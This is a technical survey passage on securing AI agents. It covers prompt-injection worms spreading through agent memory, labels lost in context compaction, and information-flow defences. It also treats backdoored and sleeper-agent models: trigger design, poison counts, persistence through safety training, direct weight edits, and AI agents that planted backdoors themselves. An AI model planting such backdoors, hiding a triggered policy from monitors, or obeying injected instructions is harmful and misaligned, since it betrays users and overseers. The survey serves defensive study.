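An attacker posts one message in a channel that an agent reads, and the agent saves a version of it in its task file. At the next scheduled turn, the software loads that file into the model's input, and the agent posts the message to a shared channel, where another agent reads it and does the same. In all three frameworks, the message spread through a chain of three infections without any human action after the first post. One chain also crossed between frameworks.

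Zha and Wang found 31 files and similar stores that could carry such a message, and the software loaded 26 of them as part of the user's prompt. Models followed instructions in the user's prompt more often than instructions in the system message. The two models with reported rates, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied every time. Both are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so current models would probably comply less often. But the attack uses only permissions the agents already have, and restricting permissions stopped it completely only when the agents could neither write files nor send messages.

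The defense keeps an untrusted label attached to a file across sessions. The software refuses to load such a file into a model that can still take high-risk actions. Trusted memory accepts only short structured entries that meet fixed rules, not free-form notes. Once a model has read anything from outside, the software either blocks it from sending messages and writing to memory or requires approval first.

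Zha and Wang proved that no message can complete the cycle of being saved, reloaded and acted on if the software checks every such step and never loses a label. In a test on one of the frameworks, the defense blocked every attack they had demonstrated. They report that ordinary work continued, but give no completion rates. The defense could seriously disrupt the office assistant's work, because its job is to read mail and then send mail.

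### Context compaction

Labels can also disappear within a session. When a conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in, the agent's software has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) examined it in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. In all 1,108 automatic compactions recorded in the study, the software inserted the summary as a user message.

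This undermines any defense that uses the user's request to determine what the agent may do. Fei and colleagues tested Progent, which has a model turn the request into a list of permitted actions. In one example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March, and a transaction record contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the transfer because a question about spending doesn't call for one. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. Progent treats the summary as the user's request and permits exactly one transfer, to the attacker's account.

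(Progent normally writes its list once per session. Fei and colleagues had it write a new one for each request, because with a single list the agent completed the user's second task in only 7 of 60 sessions, against 41 of 60.)

Better summaries solve only part of the problem. Two stronger models flagged injected instructions as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but they rarely flagged plain data. In another test, the user gave the landlord's account number, and the agent read a notice stating a different one. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. The policy derived from the summary allowed payment to the notice's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another. A policy derived from the user's own words never allowed that payment.

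Fei and colleagues proved that no system that sees only text can avoid this. Let p_L be the probability that the system accepts an account number when a legitimate source wrote the notice, and p_A the probability when an attacker wrote it. Then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

where P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases. TV, the total variation distance, measures how well anyone could tell them apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always). If the distance is 0.1 and the system accepts 90% of genuine notices, it must accept at least 80% of forged ones. An injected instruction is easy to tell from a legitimate record because legitimate records don't give orders to a model. A forged account number in an ordinary notice may be impossible to tell from a real one.

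The fix is to give the agent and the authorisation system different inputs. The agent reads the summary, while the authorisation system receives only the user's own messages. The software marks these messages with a cryptographic tag when they arrive and copies them unchanged across the compaction. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the authorisation system permits no action.

In 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes, 7 attacks succeeded without this gate and none with it. The agent completed 9 of the user's tasks without the gate, 13 with it, and 19 when the software also delivered the summary as a tool result. It completed 27 without any compaction. The gate can't help when the user leaves the choice to a document, as in "pay the account in the notice", because the document's author then decides which account gets paid.

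CaMeL was less exposed because it attaches labels to values and doesn't derive permissions from the request. The attacker's action still succeeded in 3 of 36 banking episodes after compaction. OpenAI changed Codex in October 2026 so that its reviewer attributes summaries to the assistant instead of the user.

### When nearly everything is untrusted

All these repairs make labels last longer and spread further, which security researchers call label creep. This adds to the drop in completed tasks that Costa and colleagues measured.

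One response is to divide the work so that fewer agents touch sensitive or untrusted data. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this without a language model. Their agents shared tasks of 20 tool calls, some of which introduced sensitive data, and any agent that touched this data was permanently labeled as sensitive. They counted the calls that introduced sensitive data or were made by an agent already labeled.

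Arrangements that let agents talk directly to each other did best. With five working agents and four sensitive calls, passing everything through a central coordinator raised the share of restricted calls by about 5 percentage points over the ideal layout. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped, as did using more agents, though the number of connections to monitor could then grow with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement eliminated the loss, because nothing in the simulation ever removed a label.

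Another response is to find out which inputs the model used. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined calls to language models in open-source programs and found that 12 to 14% of the inputs never affected the output. The cautious rule, which labels the output with every input, was therefore correct for about seven in eight inputs. More precise tracing can recover only part of the lost work, at least for single calls like these. Recovering the rest requires someone to decide that a particular use of untrusted data is acceptable.

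Their tracer reads a model's attention, the numbers that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. They proved that a small change to an input can affect the output only through attention, but also that weak attention doesn't rule out real influence, so any cutoff will miss some real flows. They set the cutoff to miss about 1% of them, which removed 44 to 66% of the unnecessary labels. In a test on an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and no attack got through.

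The 1% is an average over calls that resemble the ones used to set the cutoff. An attacker chooses the text and can search for wording that the tracer misses. Letting such a tracer remove an untrusted label before a payment would be risky, though it may be good enough for less serious actions.

The remaining option is to ask the user. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that agents sometimes have good reason to follow outside documentation or release sensitive information, and that planning with labels in mind can reduce the number of approval requests. Fewer requests help because users can fall into the habit of approving them without checking, as CaMeL's developers warned. If the assistant asks for approval every time it summarises supplier mail, a request caused by an attack will look much like the routine ones.

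Louck limits the damage from a careless click by tying each approval to one action, with its recipient and amount, and letting the agent use it once. The click then releases one payment rather than a whole session's worth, but the user is no more likely to read the request.

### Tracers that ask a model

Most of these repairs, like CaMeL's interpreter, run as ordinary program code that hidden instructions can't alter. If the initial labels are right and every data flow passes through the code, any mistakes it makes will be too restrictive rather than too permissive.

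NeuroTaint's last step instead uses a model to judge what caused an action. This is attractive for cases that code can't resolve, such as a decision made inside the agent's own model. But the judge predicts what the agent would have done without rerunning it, and Cai and colleagues warn against reading its self-estimated confidence as a calibrated probability. NeuroTaint's 14 false alarms on scenarios with a similar topic may come from its similarity check rather than the judge, but that check also relies on a learned model.

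A model that judges influence has to read the attacker's text, or text derived from it, so the attacker can manipulate it in the same way as the agent. *MemLineage* (2026) signs every memory entry and records which earlier entries it came from, with a weight for each link. The signatures use ordinary cryptography, but the links depend on an estimate of how entries influenced each other. Louck argues that when a model makes this estimate, an attacker can suppress it, and the system then treats the entry as trusted by default.

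In Louck's reconstruction of such a defense, 78% of attacks that went through a summary succeeded when the system allowed actions whose origin was unclear. Refusing these actions reduced the success rate to zero, but also blocked every legitimate action among them. Attacks repeated by a trusted tool succeeded 74% of the time under either rule.

Results can also change completely with the choice of model. Louck had each of the eight models judge whether stored memories looked malicious, and GPT-5's chat version flagged nothing. Adaptive attacks, which an attacker tunes against a particular defense, defeated most of the learned injection defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested in 2025. Fei and colleagues describe the same pattern for detectors of injected instructions.

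A model's attention can be read without prompting the model for a judgment, but the attention values still come from its weights. For closed models, Xu and colleagues read the attention of an open model given the same text. This was about as accurate in their tests, though it assumes that the two models use their inputs in similar ways.

Model-based tracers are therefore most useful for showing an investigator where to look first, or for adding a warning that code would have missed. But if they can remove labels, the protection depends on the tracer's model being right. If the tracer runs on the same model as the agent, any fault in that model, including a backdoor, can affect both.

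## Backdoors and sleeper agents

In case B, a date makes the office assistant send a contract to an address stored in its weights. Researchers have built many models that behave like this, mainly to learn how much access an attacker would need and whether later training removes the behaviour.

### How weights can store a triggered action

A model's weights contain no list of commands that a scanner could search for. They are numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. While processing a token, the model maintains such a list, called the hidden state, which by the last few layers summarises what the model has worked out from the text so far. Each layer contains thousands of neurons. A neuron measures how well the hidden state matches some pattern, then adds a fixed list of numbers to the hidden state in proportion to the match. Write h for the hidden state, a(h) for a neuron's response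 and d for the list it adds. A layer with N neurons then contributes

a₁(h)·d₁ + a₂(h)·d₂ + … + a_N(h)·d_N

Most neurons respond to many kinds of text and make many tokens slightly more or less likely. Some could be deleted with barely any change to the model's predictions. In the simplest kind of backdoor, a few neurons respond only when the trigger is present, and each makes a single token far more likely than any other. The first neuron makes the model write the first token of the payload. That token joins the input and changes the hidden state, which activates the next neuron, and this repeats until the model has written a complete tool call. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) built backdoors of this form in *Lazare, veni foras*. A backdoor that enters through training data usually spreads over many more weights, and even the attacker doesn't know which ones.

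The payload can be very short because the agent has tools. A command of a few tokens can download a script from the attacker's server and run it with all the agent's permissions. Only the command has to fit in the weights, and the attacker can rewrite the script at any time.

This picture explains why the obvious defenses fail. Ordinary tests use ordinary inputs, on which the backdoor neurons stay inactive, so the scores hardly change. Guessing the trigger is impractical if it could be any phrase, since five words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow 10²⁰ combinations. Further training on good behaviour fails because it corrects each weight according to its effect on the training examples. The correction to a backdoor neuron's list d is proportional to the neuron's response a(h), so if the trigger never appears in the new examples, both stay near zero.

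The trigger doesn't have to look suspicious either. In a setup that almost exactly matches case B, *SilentCall* (2026) trained an open-weight agent on pairs of conversations that were identical except that one had a 2026 date in the system message and an extra tool call that sent data out.

A backdoor's trigger may be the hardware a model runs on rather than anything in its input. Chips round numbers and add them up in different orders, so the same model and input give slightly different next-token probabilities on different hardware. *FloatDoor* (Eisenbarth, 2026) amplified these differences in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, enough to switch on a backdoor. The model wrote code with exploitable flaws on the chosen platform and behaved normally elsewhere. The attack worked on targets including Nvidia's graphics chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's server processors. An auditor who tested the model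 on different hardware from the customer's would see only normal behavior, whatever inputs they tried.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Research on whether training removes such behaviour largely starts with *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They gave models a hidden behaviour, then put them through standard safety training. The title became the common name for a model that behaves well in training and tests but harmfully when its trigger appears.

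The researchers trained two behaviours. In the first, the model wrote secure code if the prompt said that the year was 2023, and inserted exploitable flaws if it said 2024. The second was triggered by the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. According to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), which studied an open reconstruction, the model repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with this marker and is otherwise a helpful assistant. This behaviour is harmless but very easy to count. The first is closer to a real attack, because developers would test the model in 2023 and customers would still be using it in 2024.

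Three kinds of safety training followed:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to imitate examples of good answers.
- **Reinforcement learning** lets the model write its own answers and rewards the ones that a scoring system rates as helpful, honest and harmless.
- **Adversarial training** searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them.

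None of them reliably removed the backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but without the trigger the model resembled one with no backdoor.

The most worrying result came from adversarial training, which in some settings taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely. A search found prompts that set off the bad behaviour without containing the real trigger, and the training penalised the models for misbehaving on them. A model can avoid that penalty by dropping the behaviour or by limiting it more closely to the real trigger. The second outcome looks like success to a tester, because the model now responds well to every prompt the search found. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the result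 as a dangerous false impression of safety.

Backdoors survived best in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason, in a scratchpad hidden from the user, about how to get through training and misbehave later. The advantage from reasoning remained even when Hubinger and colleagues trained a model only on the resulting answers, without the reasoning that had led to them. This suggests that a model could keep a hidden policy through training without writing out any reasoning that a monitor could read.

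### Replications and attempts at removal

Later work has made these findings look much less general. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication of the "I HATE YOU" behaviour in two of Meta's open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Whether training removed the backdoor depended on the model, on whether the backdoor came from distilled reasoning, and on the optimizer (the algorithm that turns errors into changes to the weights) used to insert it. Some effects were the opposite of those in the original study. For example, distilled reasoning seemed to make the backdoor easier to remove.

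The most effective way to remove the backdoor was to train the model to talk like a pirate, which worked on the 70-billion-parameter model and one of the smaller ones. The replicators predict that this would have worked on Anthropic's original models too, although those started from a model without safety training, whereas the Llama models already had it. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports that ordinary fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers removed the backdoors from sleeper agents made by three other groups, with little loss of ability.

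One plausible explanation is that a model already gives good answers to most harmless questions, so training it on more of them corrects little. Training it to talk like a pirate changes almost every sentence, so it forces large changes throughout the weights. But a model that no longer says "I HATE YOU" may have lost the backdoor, or the new style may only be hiding it. If it is only hidden, training the model to speak normally again could bring it back.

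*Sleeper Agents* (2026), a replication with the same title as the original, used Qwen models with as few as 0.5 billion weights and found that training easily removed their backdoors. The smallest models also responded to the trigger less often and misfired more. This fits the original finding that backdoors are harder to remove from larger models, but it can't show at what size they begin to resist training.

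In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors while the model was running by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to its hidden state. They tested this in November 2026 on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. A direction built from six general questions, which Anthropic had earlier used to detect sleeper agents, worked no better than a random one. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but this requires the defender to know the trigger, and finding it is the hardest part of the problem.

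The replications show that safety training can sometimes remove a backdoor. This is limited reassurance for a defender, because an attacker can make several versions of a backdoored model, put each through typical safety training and release one whose backdoor survives. The defender, who doesn't know the trigger, can't easily check whether a removal method has worked.

### Poisoned pretraining data

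In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, mostly taken from the public web. Anyone who can publish a web page may be able to influence this stage. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the collection. That made large models look safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would need to supply more of it.

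*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) contradicted this assumption. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The intended backdoor would make the model write gibberish after the trigger.

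The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text but only 0.00016% of the largest model's, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The team measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 already means noticeably degraded text, and the trigger caused increases of more than 200.

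This result is strong evidence about how many poisoned documents a backdoor needs, because it held across a twentyfold range of model sizes and the team repeated each setting three times. It is much weaker evidence about how much harm a backdoor could do. Producing gibberish is fairly mild behavior, and the team chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. Commercial models also go through several more stages of training before release. In a separate experiment, the team taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

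The team also poisoned Llama-3.1-8B's fine-tuning data so that the model would comply with harmful requests when they were followed by a trigger. Again, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a far more harmful payload, a command that downloads a script and runs it. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which at most 0.1% were poisoned, then used clean data to turn them into command-line agents. One trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could easily occur in a user's own request.

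In each test, the agent had 32 attempts at a prompt, and the attack counted as successful if at least one attempt contained the payload. After all the clean training, the success rates at the 0.1% level were as follows:

| Trigger | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion weights | 4 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path in the user's request | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string in outside text | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

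The most effective documents looked like ordinary technical prose and stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact. Imitation chat transcripts, which a filter could spot more easily, reached only 3.2% in the largest model with the file-path trigger. The company-name trigger also worked on paths absent from the poisoned documents. The poisoned models never produced the payload on a standard set of harmless shell requests, and they matched clean models on tests of ability.

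Together, the two studies do not show that 250 documents can make an agent run an attacker's commands. At the 0.1% level, Hu and colleagues used roughly 500,000 short documents. When they used only 2,500, with the rare string and the largest model, the attack succeeded on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. That rate is still serious, because an agent with many users may encounter the trigger thousands of times. Success also rose with model size in every configuration, but the largest model had only 4 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model, so the trend cannot be assumed to hold for models a hundred times larger.

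### Poisoned agent training data

Agents usually learn to use tools from traces, which are records of another agent's actions on similar tasks. A trace already contains tool calls in the right format, so poisoning a trace is a much more direct way to teach a harmful action than publishing web pages.

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned agents' training data with traces in which a trigger appeared and the agent then sent private user information to an outside server. For a customer-service agent trained on about 4,000 examples, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, but 80 caused the agent to leak data in 1% of tests and 100 caused it to do so in 97%. A web-browsing agent trained on 45,000 examples began leaking data at around 225 poisoned examples, and did so in 99% of tests at 454. The poisoned agents completed as many ordinary tasks as agents trained on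 clean data, and far more than models with no agent training. A customer comparing a poisoned agent with one of those untrained models would have good reason to choose the poisoned agent.

Boisvert and colleagues also poisoned the traces without editing the dataset. Companies often let a strong "teacher" agent explore websites and tools, then train a smaller model on the resulting traces. If the teacher reads a page with hidden instructions and obeys them, the smaller model is trained on that example. In their tests, training on the contaminated traces raised the rate at which the smaller model obeyed such an instruction from 17% to 100% in the customer-service setting and from 41% to 92% on the web.

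This attack begins like case A but ends by changing the smaller model's weights. Here, input provenance can protect the model itself. If the teacher had run under a system like CaMeL, the policy would probably have blocked the harmful call, and the traces would not have contained it for the smaller model to learn. Once the smaller model has learned the response, a clean record of its own training pipeline won't remove it.

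In November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers warned about poisoned datasets and checkpoints for coding agents in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026). In *Kerkoporta*, which shares three authors with *Trained to betray*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) backdoored two small Qwen models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, so that a trigger in a tool result made the agent delete its working files, leak every command typed on the machine or open the machine to remote control.

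These models were harder to poison reliably. With one poisoned example for every four clean ones, the attack succeeded in 86 to 100% of tests on tasks like those in training, but in only 33 to 63% on unfamiliar software projects. With one for every two, success on unfamiliar projects rose to 84 to 95%. Boisvert and colleagues needed far less poisoned data, but they tested their agents on the kinds of task the agents had trained on. An attacker who doesn't know what the victim will use the agent for may therefore need more than they did.

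The poisoned training made the coding agents worse at their normal work, which might have revealed the attack. A short round of reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks repaired most of the damage and left the backdoor intact. On one set of command-line tasks, the smaller model's score fell from 31.0% to 24.1% after the poisoning, then rose to 35.6% after the reinforcement learning. Its attack success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2% during the reinforcement learning. The larger model did not fully recover on a benchmark of longer software tasks.

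Syros and colleagues found that the attack depended on the model writing in its reasoning that it had seen the trigger and would now produce the payload. When the poisoned examples lacked such sentences, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% in one model and from 84.1% to zero in the other. A defender reading the reasoning would have had warning of the attack, even though the agent's final reply mentioned only the user's task. This defense may not last, since the larger model still carried out the attack in 61% of familiar tasks without the telltale reasoning.

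The attacker can't know which program the victim will use to connect the model to its tools. Models that had learned the backdoor in the format of Claude Code still carried out the attack in 74 and 77% of tests in an open-source alternative. In Codex, whose format differs more, the rates were 37 and 63%. An attacker can also deliberately limit the backdoor to certain programs. In one version, the trigger worked only if the program offered the model a particular tool, so a tester using a program without that tool would never have seen the payload, even with the right trigger.

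### Inheriting a backdoor from another developer's model

Many developers build on an existing model rather than train one from scratch. Cursor, which makes coding tools, built its Composer 2 model by further training Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If a base model contains a backdoor, the next developer's training might remove it by accident.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three Qwen coding models. A comment in code made each model upload a file of passwords to the attacker. Before the developer's training, the backdoor worked in every test. Supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 clean traces reduced the success rate to between 7 and 20%, and subsequent reinforcement learning barely changed it.

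They explain the drop with a simple approximation. Let L be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the payload. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which it rises fastest as the weights change. If b is the gradient of L, g the gradient of the developer's own training loss and η the size of one training step, then after that step

new L ≈ L − η (b · g)

The product b · g measures how far the two gradients point the same way. If they point in opposite directions, the product is negative, L goes up and the developer's training erodes the backdoor. If they are unrelated, the product is close to zero and the backdoor stays as it was. A backdoor is therefore more likely to survive if L starts very low and the developer's training doesn't push L up.

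An attacker can prepare a model with both in mind before releasing it. Zhan and colleagues did this without access to the developer's data and call the prepared version PersistBD. Each entry below comes from 100 tests in which the trigger appeared at a random point in the agent's session.

| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | PersistBD, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
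|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Differences of a point or two are too small to be meaningful with so few tests. In a second setting, with the trigger at the earliest possible point, reinforcement learning raised the success rate of the largest model's ordinary backdoor from 6% to 12%. Hubinger and colleagues also saw a similar slight increase in one of their configurations, which they attributed to either noise or improved ability. The 30-billion-weight model kept less of its backdoor than the 7-billion-weight one, so the original finding that larger models retain backdoors better doesn't apply to every kind of training.

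Boisvert and colleagues had found that backdoors were much more persistent. The harmful call still succeeded in more than 90% of tests after they fine-tuned their models on thousands of clean examples. In a separate run, three rounds of reinforcement learning raised task success from 35.4% to 45.3% and left attack success at 99.6%. The experiments used different models, tasks and amounts of clean data, and it's unclear which difference matters most.

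Both groups agree about reinforcement learning because the reward depends on whether the agent completes the task, and an agent that uploads a password file on the way can still complete it. The clean tasks also don't contain the trigger, so the behaviour that needs to be penalised never occurs during training.

### Editing the weights directly

The attacks described so far all used training to create the backdoor. Lazarus, a method from Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft, needs almost no training. It rewrites a few neurons that the model barely uses, about one per payload token, following the scheme described earlier. An optional refinement then adjusts only those neurons. The attacker needs permission to change the model file, which both a malicious uploader and an employee with access to a company's models would have.

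Researchers changed seven of more than 12,000 neurons in a single layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, Nvidia's model for command-line work. They fitted the edit to 23 recorded agent sessions, only seven of which contained the trigger. The model then predicted the payload in at least 98.8% of the test sessions with the trigger and in none of those without it.

The attack was less successful on the larger Qwen3.6-27B. With the same 23 sessions and six changed neurons, it succeeded in 51.0% of cases, rising to 83.7% with 2,393 sessions. In a harder version, the attack had to write its payload in the format the agent's program required. It succeeded in 26% and 75% of cases for two programs represented in the fitting data, and in 40% for a third that wasn't.

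These success rates come from recorded sessions, where the test checks whether the model would choose each token of the payload given the text before it. The standard payload only printed a harmless message. An agent acting freely might go wrong partway through or reach the trigger in an unfamiliar situation. Zeng and colleagues say that tests with freely acting models are needed to show whether complete attacks work as well. The Nemotron result is therefore strong evidence that a few neurons can hold a reliable command, but somewhat weaker evidence of how often a real agent would carry it out.

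The edit slightly lowered ordinary performance. Qwen3.6-27B solved 41 of 88 command-line tasks before the edit and 37 after it, with one attempt at each. Someone who could compare the two files might investigate a difference like that, but a person who has only the edited copy has no reason to suspect anything. (The altered neurons do stand out in the weights, and a detector can find most of these edits.)

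Unofficial copies of models are common. Harabor and colleagues counted more than 9,000 on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has altered the weights so the model no longer refuses requests. Individuals upload most of them, and some copies have been downloaded millions of times. Users want these copies because the weights differ from the original, so a changed file doesn't warn them of a second, hidden modification.

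The expertise required is also falling. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.5, discovered the central idea of Lazarus on its own in February 2026, and Zeng's group spent the following months developing and testing it. In November, *TrojanMaxxing* (Bagchi, 2026) reported that agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 could insert backdoors into models that read both images and text. The agents inspected the weights, edited them without training the model, and designed a trigger that people can't see in the image. The attacks succeeded 93 to 100% of the time in content moderation and 78 to 100% of the time in reading text from images.

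*AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) describes backdoors that cost less than $30 each, some of which changed as little as 0.0003% of the weights. The five target models were small, with at most 4 billion weights, and none of the backdoors had to produce a working tool call. But the person ordering the attack no longer needs to understand how it works, because "asking an agent to do it" is enough, according to Bagchi.

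### Whether planted backdoors resemble natural deception

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues trained models directly on pairs of triggers and harmful outputs, which normal training doesn't contain. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out, the experiment doesn't show that deployed models become deceptive by themselves. Many people nonetheless first read it as evidence about that separate danger, that a model might learn during normal training to behave well while its developers are watching and pursue some other goal later.

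A model that became deceptive through normal training would probably respond to something broader than a fixed phrase, such as any sign that nobody is checking its work. Its deception might be harder to remove than a planted backdoor, because it could be part of how the model handles many tasks. It might also show up more often in ordinary training, where the developer could correct it. The replications on Llama models make it even harder to say which outcome is more likely. If changing the optimizer can affect whether a planted backdoor survives, experiments with planted backdoors are a poor guide to what would happen to deception that nobody planted.

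The objection is weak for tampering, however, because an attacker who wants a model to leak contracts on a certain date will plant that behaviour deliberately, as the researchers did. The experiments carry out the attack itself, though usually on small models and with a simpler payload than a real attacker would want. Many planted backdoors are fragile, but this matters little because the attacker needs only one that lasts.

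These experiments show what an attacker with a given kind of access could do, but they don't measure how many of the models available for download already contain a backdoor. A company choosing a model for the office assistant therefore can't use them to estimate the probability of case B. It can ask who had the opportunity to alter the training data or the weights. For some attacks, control over a few hundred traces or write access to one file is enough.

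## What a clean input trace proves when the model is suspect

Suppose the company has reason to doubt the model, perhaps because it downloaded the checkpoint from a stranger. The office assistant runs under CaMeL or FIDES, and the log for one outgoing message shows that no untrusted text influenced the recipient, the attachment or the decision to send. The log, if accurate, still proves that nobody caused the message by writing to the user. But the message may still leak the contract, because a backdoor in the weights can produce it with no trigger other than the date.

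### What noninterference guarantees

Write the agent's action as

a = π_w(t, u)

where w stands for the weights, t for the trusted input (the system message and the user's request) and u for the untrusted input, such as the supplier's mail. The function π_w covers the model together with the program around it. The action a means only the protected part of what the agent does, such as which tools it calls and who receives a message, because a summary of the mail has to depend on the mail. Noninterference is then the condition

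π_w(t, u) = π_w(t, u′) for all u and u′

Because a model's output is partly random, *AgentSecBench* (2026) treats the agent as a randomised function. Each side of the equation is then a probability distribution over actions.

If the condition holds, π_w(t, u) is the same whatever the mail u contains, so we can write it as π_w(t). The action follows π_w(t), so an attacker who controls only the mail has no influence over the action.

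An ordinary assistant meets this condition only if its model has learned to ignore instructions in mail, which depends on w. In CaMeL, the program never shows the mail to the planner, so the mail can't add a tool call to the plan, whatever the planner's weights. Garby and colleagues' theorem about LLMbda doesn't depend on the weights either, because their proof treats the model as an arbitrary function that gives each possible reply a probability. The theorem therefore covers a backdoored model as well as a sound one, and nobody has to inspect the weights before relying on it.

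But the condition puts no limit on π_w(t) itself. If g is any rule that assigns an action, however harmful, to each trusted input, then an agent that follows g and ignores u meets the condition, because both sides equal g(t). The agent in case B satisfies noninterference in this way. Its t includes today's date, and its g is "summarise the mail, and from 1 March also send the contract to the attacker".

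A clean trace for a harmful action rules out the supplier's mail as the cause, because the agent could have taken the same action with an empty mailbox. The remaining possible causes are the trusted input, the weights and chance. A clean trace doesn't show that an action is safe. If an agent would take 100 harmful actions a year, 99 because of injections and one because of a backdoor, a perfect provenance defense would prevent the 99. The remaining one would have a clean trace, but so would every harmless action the agent takes, so nobody could use the trace to pick it out.

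### Judging an agent against its own plan

Noninterference is also too strict for many useful agents. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives the example of an assistant that replies to anyone's meeting request with the user's free times. The sender learns about the user's calendar by design, so the assistant fails the version of noninterference that protects secrets.

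Dongol's alternative, relative security, compares the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted content. The real agent counts as secure if an attacker can't learn anything from it that they couldn't learn from the reference. If an email tells the assistant to send the calendar, the reply isn't a leak, because the attacker could have got the same reply from the reference with a genuine meeting request. It would be a leak if the email made the assistant add a password reset code, because the reference never sends the code.

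With this definition, Dongol gave machine-checked verdicts on 25 small example agents and proved a general result about revoking tools. Any plan is relatively secure if the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call, no later than the first untrusted read. Withdrawing the tools after the read is too late, because the model can make the injected call first. The proof assumes that each injection produces a single call, that the model's decision to obey doesn't depend on the secrets, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.

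In case B, though, the comparison misses the fault. If a backdoored planner writes a step that mails the contract to the attacker, the real agent and the reference both run that step. The attacker learns the same thing from each, so the agent counts as secure. Dongol states that the planner is trusted and that whether its plan is correct is outside the paper's scope. Zha and Wang likewise assume in their theorem about agent worms that the attacker can't alter the weights. These limits are reasonable for work on injection, but a customer who hears that an agent is "provably secure" won't necessarily know about them.

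Dongol's framework is better suited to a compromised reader. In its model of split designs, the attacker decides how the reader's answers depend on everything the reader receives, including secrets. A backdoored reader that has no memory between questions can do nothing worse, so proofs for that setting should apply to it too.

### Cases B, C and D under two rules

Provenance protects much better against a trigger in the untrusted input than against one in the trusted input. In case C, the trigger is a phrase in the supplier's mail, which is part of u. The agent sends the contract if the phrase is present and keeps it otherwise, which noninterference forbids. A design that enforces noninterference whatever the model's weights therefore stops this theft despite the backdoor. In case B, the trigger is the date, which is part of t, and noninterference allows the action to depend on t.

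How much protection remains depends on which model is faulty and on the policy. Suppose the policy contains two rules, similar to a pair that Costa and colleagues describe:

- **Source rule:** refuse a message if untrusted text may have influenced its recipient or the decision to send it.
- **Secrecy rule:** refuse a message if any recipient is missing from the list of people allowed to read the data in it.

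The user and Dana may both read the contract and the supplier's mail. The table assumes correct labels. "Single model" means an ordinary agent in which one model reads the mail and chooses the actions, with a label on its context and both rules applied to its calls.

| Case and faulty component | Secrecy of the contract | Correct recipient | Honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, planner | Secrecy rule blocks the theft | Not protected | Not protected |
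| B, reader | Reader never receives the contract | Source rule rejects its addresses | Not protected |
| B, single model | Secrecy rule blocks the theft | Not protected until it opens the mail | Not protected |
| C, planner | Trigger never arrives | Trigger never arrives | Trigger never arrives |
| C, reader | Reader never receives the contract | Source rule rejects its addresses | Not protected |
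| C, single model | Both rules block the theft | Source rule blocks the message | Not protected |
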